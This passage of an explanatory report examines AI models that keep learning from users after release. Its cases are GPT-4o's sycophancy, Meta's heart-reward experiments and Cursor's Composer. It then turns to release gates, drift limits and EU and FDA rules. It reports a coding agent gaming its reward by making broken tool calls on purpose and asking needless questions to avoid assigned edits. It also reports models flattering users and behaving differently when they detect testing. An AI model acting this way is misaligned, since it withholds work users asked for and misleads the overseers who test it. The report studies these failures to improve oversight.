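Training on feedback made the replies better overall but no safer, even though the reward model had also learned from safety data. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model scored many things besides safety and approved some unsafe replies. They then added examples in which the model answers an unsafe message by suggesting a change of subject. When every example used the same reply, the model gave it far too often. They fixed this by varying the reply and training the model not to give it in harmless conversations, much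 as adding harmless messages that resemble unsafe ones to a replay buffer limits over-refusal. The safety scores above 99% are probably too high, because the classifier that picked out the unsafe training examples also judged the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Nobody had attacked the model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

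This was a planned batch update that went through a full round of tests. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It has not published a test that removes the ratings and leaves the other changes in place, so the ratings' contribution is the company's own estimate. The estimate is plausible because rewarding approval produced similar behaviour in experiments with simulated users.

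Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, but none of those that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users of the new version with users of the old one, and the users who got the new version liked it. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it mainly measured ratings and usage, and the model's fault was that it pleased people too much.

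The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which made it less sycophantic, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that updated its model every five hours would have released 14 more checkpoints between that Friday and Monday, each trained partly on conversations with a sycophantic model.

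OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, let faults in personality or honesty block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and invite volunteers to try some updates early. Sycophancy tests may not be enough, since a standard one barely detected the drift in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

### Hearts and engagement at Meta

Meta ran a more controlled test of how training on users' reactions changes a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in how much reward they received for answers likely to get a heart emoji. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

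Hearts became 9.7% more common with the moderate weight and 28% more common with the high one. Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the high one, and the safety score fell with both. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of the original version's messages and 2.8% of the high-weight version's. The high-weight version sometimes said it turn after turn to users who had not finished.

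The reward model also gave proper refusals lower scores, because people rarely react to them with a heart. Filtering these cases out of its training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to protect refusals. This is direct evidence from live users that training on their approval discourages refusals, and that a safety reward with a fixed weight only partly offsets this effect. However, the researchers measured safety with a reward model's score and did not report how many harmful requests each version carried out.

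Meta's system for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger shows the same pressures over a longer period. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the system, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Meta's training used two safeguards from the earlier experiments. It started from the general-purpose Llama 3.1 model and mixed safety data and some of Llama's original training examples with the new conversations.

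Version 12 still went wrong. In a week-long A/B test, its users engaged with it 2.9% less deeply than users of the previous version did with theirs. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on Meta's internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The developers concluded that version 12 had learned to exploit the first reward model's mistakes. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models' win rates, as a warning.

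In another of their experiments, the chatbot came to use more emojis because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. The average number of emojis in its answers rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, even though they had hidden all emojis from the reward model. A chatbot can therefore still pick up a bad habit from its training prompts after a developer corrects the reward.

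Needless refusals on users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions. The developers tracked 12 such measures of the chatbot's answers throughout, but not its compliance with harmful requests. The chatbot may therefore have learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, or it may have become less likely to refuse any request.

### Cursor's updates every few hours

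Cursor has the fastest published cycle of any of these companies. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

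0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

As a result, the number of suggestions fell by 21% and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. If both figures are relative to the old model and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer bad suggestions.

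Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job, since it reads files, runs commands and edits code over several steps. Jackson and colleagues describe its training cycle in their post on Composer. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, usually within an hour of an edit. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses those rewards to update all the model's weights. Cursor then runs tests on the new checkpoint, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, and releases the checkpoint if it shows no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours.

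Cursor trains on real users because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. If the 2.28% increase is relative and 80% of edits survived before, about 82% would survive now. That gain is modest, but a company that updates several times a day could accumulate many like it.

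Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose. This probably happened because honest attempts at these tasks mostly earned bad rewards, so training made them less likely but did not make broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

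The other escape was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose reward for code it did not write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, so no single question looked like a fault. But the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of answers that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab was deliberately designed to get zero reward for doing nothing, but a similar rule let Composer avoid work that users had asked it to do.

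Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more incentive to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. Users who want working code will object, so every attempt at cheating becomes a bug report. Both of these cases fit the argument, since broken commands and needless questions annoy programmers. The argument fails when users like the fault, as they liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, or cannot see it. A programmer may keep an edit for months without noticing that it contains a security hole, and a system that rewards the model for edits that survive would reward that one too.

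The post on Composer reports no safety measurements, such as rates of harmful compliance, over-refusal or insecure code, and does not mention rehearsing safety examples. Cursor may do all of this privately, but its published results do not show whether the model still refuses harmful requests after hundreds of updates.

Tests between updates may also miss problems if the model can detect that it is being tested. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes detect whether its environment is real or simulated, and that it behaves differently in training than in use. Training on simulated tasks does not prevent reward hacking either, since Cursor found it when training Composer 2.5 on invented coding tasks.

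Cursor plans to adapt the method to longer tasks, where users judge a finished result every few hours, and is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. Each version would need its own tests. Outside language models, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender for which training directly on viewers' behaviour raised watch time slightly more than training on a reward model's predictions. The report argues that real feedback is less open to reward hacking, but Cursor's experience gives some reason to doubt this.

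### What these cases cannot show

None of these companies kept a comparable group of users on an unchanged model for months while other users received every update. Their A/B tests do have control groups, but they usually compare a new version with a recent one, and Meta's lasted a week. These tests can show that users liked one update more than another, but not how much a model has changed after a hundred updates, or whether the change came from feedback, new data or a shift in who uses the product.

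Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI explained its failure after users had noticed it. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called its first account "relatively thin" before OpenAI published a fuller one. A company that finds a fault privately has less reason to describe it, and one whose product got worse may publish nothing. We can therefore learn little from published cases about how often live learning goes wrong.

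The failures that came to light were mostly quick or conspicuous. Tay's took hours and GPT-4o's took days, while Composer's editing rate fell steeply enough to stand out on a chart. If each update instead lowered a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, a test with 1,000 requests could not reliably distinguish the change from chance, but after a month of updates every five hours the rate would have fallen by about 14 points. Users would see no sudden change to complain about, and some would welcome fewer refusals. Comparing the updated model with the original would reveal this drift. Xu and colleagues made that comparison for BlenderBot and found that feedback had not made it safer. Cursor updates its model far more often but has not published such a comparison.

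## Tests and rules for models that change after release

A safety test result applies to only one checkpoint. If the model is frozen, the result holds for what users get until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that testing by government safety institutes depends on the model staying the same. An institute's report is useful because the developer then releases the model that the institute tested. If a model changes every five hours, a two-week evaluation will end 67 updates after it began.

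The Oxford analysis describes such evaluations as having a "half-life". How long a result remains valid depends on what the model learns, so testers can't set a fixed expiry date. CodeBot's results could become outdated even if it still refused harmful requests. It might pick up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, so an earlier test that found it poor at hacking would no longer be accurate. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more cautiously than it answers users. After an accident, investigators would have to work out whether the original training or the later learning was at fault.

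### Four proposals from Oxford

The Initiative suggests four remedies and acknowledges that none is fully developed.

A limit on drift would set how far a model could move from the version that evaluators examined before it needed a new evaluation. The hard part is choosing how to measure that distance. How far the weights have moved is a poor measure, because six training steps on harmful examples were enough to remove most of Llama's refusals. Changes in internal activity can also mislead, as Mistral's refusal direction did. Changes in test scores are more useful because they measure behaviour, though only in the situations the tests cover.

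Update logs would record what the model learned after release. They have the same strengths and privacy drawbacks as the provenance records that help developers trace poisoned data.

Separating the stable parts of a network from the changeable ones would protect safety training best, but today's models don't divide up this way. Even SafeAnchor's protected directions did not prevent all of the loss of safety. A separate frozen classifier that checks requests and answers is much easier to isolate, but it would probably have let GPT-4o's flattery through, since flattery doesn't look dangerous.

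Under continuing certification, regulators would monitor a model constantly instead of approving it once. No regulator could study 144 new versions a month in any depth, so in practice regulators would have to approve the developer's procedure for testing and releasing updates, and then check that the developer follows it.

### A release gate

A release gate is a set of checks that every new checkpoint must pass before users get it. The experiments and failures described so far suggest a gate with six steps.

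1. Save the candidate checkpoint together with its standing instructions, its replay buffer and a record of the data it learned from. Testers then examine exactly what users would get.
2. Run safety tests on requests that appear in neither the training data nor the replay buffer. Report each category of harm separately, and include situations where users' approval conflicts with good conduct.
3. Run over-refusal tests on harmless lookalikes, with their own limit.
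4. Compare the results with those of the previous release and of a fixed reference version that testers have examined thoroughly.
5. Release the checkpoint to a small share of users, then to more.
6. Go back to an approved checkpoint if a result crosses a limit set beforehand, and remove the suspect data so that the restored model doesn't learn from it again.

Staged release can catch rare faults that tests miss. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of producing it. If the product handles a million conversations a day, releasing the update to 1% of users gives 10,000 conversations on the first day, which raises the chance to 63%. Somebody still has to notice the fault, so the provider should have reviewers or another model check these conversations rather than rely on users' ratings.

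The full set of pre-release tests may take too long to run between updates. A provider could run short automatic tests on every checkpoint and longer ones, with human testers, once a week. It would treat only checkpoints that had passed the longer tests as safe to roll back to.

Cursor runs tests before each release, and OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version, so parts of this gate are practical. But neither company has published results showing that its checks would catch a gradual loss of refusals.

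### Why the reference version has to stay fixed

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful test requests, and its developer accepts any update that lowers the rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. The table shows what happens if every update lowers the rate by exactly that much. The last column adds a rule that the total drop since the reference version may not exceed two percentage points.

| Update | Refusal rate | Loss since previous version | Loss since reference | Compared with previous version only | Compared with reference too |
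|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Release | Release |
| 4 | 96.0% | 0.5 | 2.0 | Release | Release |
| 5 | 95.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | Release | Stop |
| 20 | 88.0% | 0.5 | 10.0 | Release | Stop |
| 100 | 48.0% | 0.5 | 50.0 | Release | Stop |

With one update every five hours, the model would lose 50 points in three weeks without ever failing the comparison with the previous version. A stricter limit per update wouldn't solve the problem, because a test of 1,000 requests can't reliably detect such small losses. The loss since the reference keeps growing, however, and after ten updates a five-point drop would stand out clearly. (Enforcing a two-point limit reliably would take several thousand requests.)

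Comparing each version with the previous one still helps to locate the update that caused a sudden drop. The reference will also need replacing eventually, for example when the provider changes its safety rules. If the latest version became the new reference every month, with another two-point drop allowed each time, the permitted loss would reach 24 points in a year. An absolute minimum, such as a refusal rate of 95%, prevents this.

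Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Qi and colleagues divided their harmful requests into 11 categories. If each category's test had a 5% chance of failing a good update by accident, independently of the others, 43% of good updates would fail at least one test. The developer needs a rule for retesting, or staff will get used to ignoring failures. A retest should use new requests and count the first result as well, since a bad checkpoint will eventually pass if it gets enough attempts.

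### When tests leak into training

The Oxford analysis also raises a problem with testing a learning model more often. The model can learn from the tests themselves, and may then learn to pass them without becoming safer.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If testers use the public version of the product, the system may save their questions and reactions with everyone else's and train on them. Users may also paste published test questions into the chat. It is safest to test a separate copy whose conversations never enter the training data, and to search new training data for the test requests and close paraphrases before each update.

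A developer can check for leakage by writing new requests of the same kinds. If the updated model refuses 98% of the old test requests but only 85% of the new ones, and the reference version refused both sets equally often, the updated model has probably learned the old test. Private tests also become less reliable with reuse, even if the model never trains on them. A developer who picks the best of many checkpoints by their scores on the same 500 requests will gradually favour checkpoints that happen to do well on those requests.

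If a developer responds to a failed test by adding the requests that revealed the failure to the replay buffer, later success on those requests shows only that the model learned those answers. The developer needs to test the model on different requests to find out whether the repair worked more widely.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act allows for systems that keep learning. It defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and safety components in some regulated products. Their providers must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the systems meet the Act's requirements.

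A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Learned changes are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which carries the Act's explanation of this rule.

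A hiring system might retrain every month on recent applications. Its provider could specify in the assessment what data the system will learn from and how far its accuracy for any group of applicants may fall. Updates within those limits would not need a new assessment, and the assessed version would serve as a fixed reference. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, stresses that learned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It notes that providers choose how broadly to draw up that assessment. Broad limits would spare a provider repeated assessments, but they would also let the system move further from what assessors examined.

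AI systems that each stay within their limits can still fail in combination. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update that makes the first system more accurate changes what its scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable even though the second system hasn't changed.

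The Act also regulates what a system learns from. *Article 15*, as posted by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers of systems that keep learning must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group and becomes more biased as it retrains on its own decisions. Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It does not prescribe a method, such as rehearsal, or specify how often to test.

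These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and at 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their designs later change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider might argue that months of learning change a system's weights but not its design, which would keep an old system outside the rules however much it had changed.

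An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk rules. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems therefore have no assessed version to compare later versions with. A company that turns such a chatbot into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it, even though another company may control updates to the underlying model.

For companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model, European Commission guidelines use a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites an argument by Hacker and Holweg that this threshold can miss changes that take little computation but have large effects. The experiments on refusals support this argument, because training on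 ten conversations was enough to remove nearly all of Llama's refusals and takes a minute fraction of the computation used in pretraining.

### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical software before manufacturers make them. Without such approval, a manufacturer generally has to file a new submission for each significant change. Congress wrote the alternative, called a predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022.

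The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the medical device. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the agreed steps. For instance, the maker of a program that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and commit in advance to a set of test images and a minimum accuracy.

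This works best when the manufacturer can say in advance what will change. The provider of a chatbot that learns from conversations doesn't know what its users will say next month. It could still write a plan based on results, with minimum refusal rates, maximum over-refusal rates and a fixed reference version. But its tests would have to represent an enormous range of conversations, whereas the X-ray program has one task, for which doctors can establish the right answers.

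There is also little public evidence about how well these plans control changes. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that past and current FDA submissions lacked the technical detail needed to judge a model's reliability and how it had changed. The FDA's experience so far shows that a regulator can approve changes in advance, but it doesn't show that the changed software stays safe. The FDA may hold information that outsiders can't see.

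### What laboratories have promised

Developers of the most capable models have made broader promises about testing after release. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that evaluations are "integral along the entire model lifecycle" and that they should keep checking whether their safeguards work. The code covers general-purpose models that could pose large-scale risks. It is voluntary, but it helps companies meet mandatory legal duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission will begin enforcing them a year later.

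A promise to keep evaluating is weaker than a release gate. A company could keep that promise by testing each update against the one before, and its model could still lose 50 points in three weeks. OpenAI made more specific promises after the GPT-4o failure. It said it would test for a particular fault and let concerns about honesty or personality block a launch, but this does not show that its tests would catch the next fault.

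The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that companies reveal little about how often they update released models, which also makes these promises hard for outsiders to check. It proposes that evaluation reports include a "validity horizon", a statement of how long their results should hold. For a model that learns from its users, a date alone would not be enough. The report could name the checkpoint that testers examined and cover later versions for 30 days, as long as their refusal and over-refusal rates stayed within two percentage points of that checkpoint's. If the company also published those rates, users and regulators could see when the report no longer applied.
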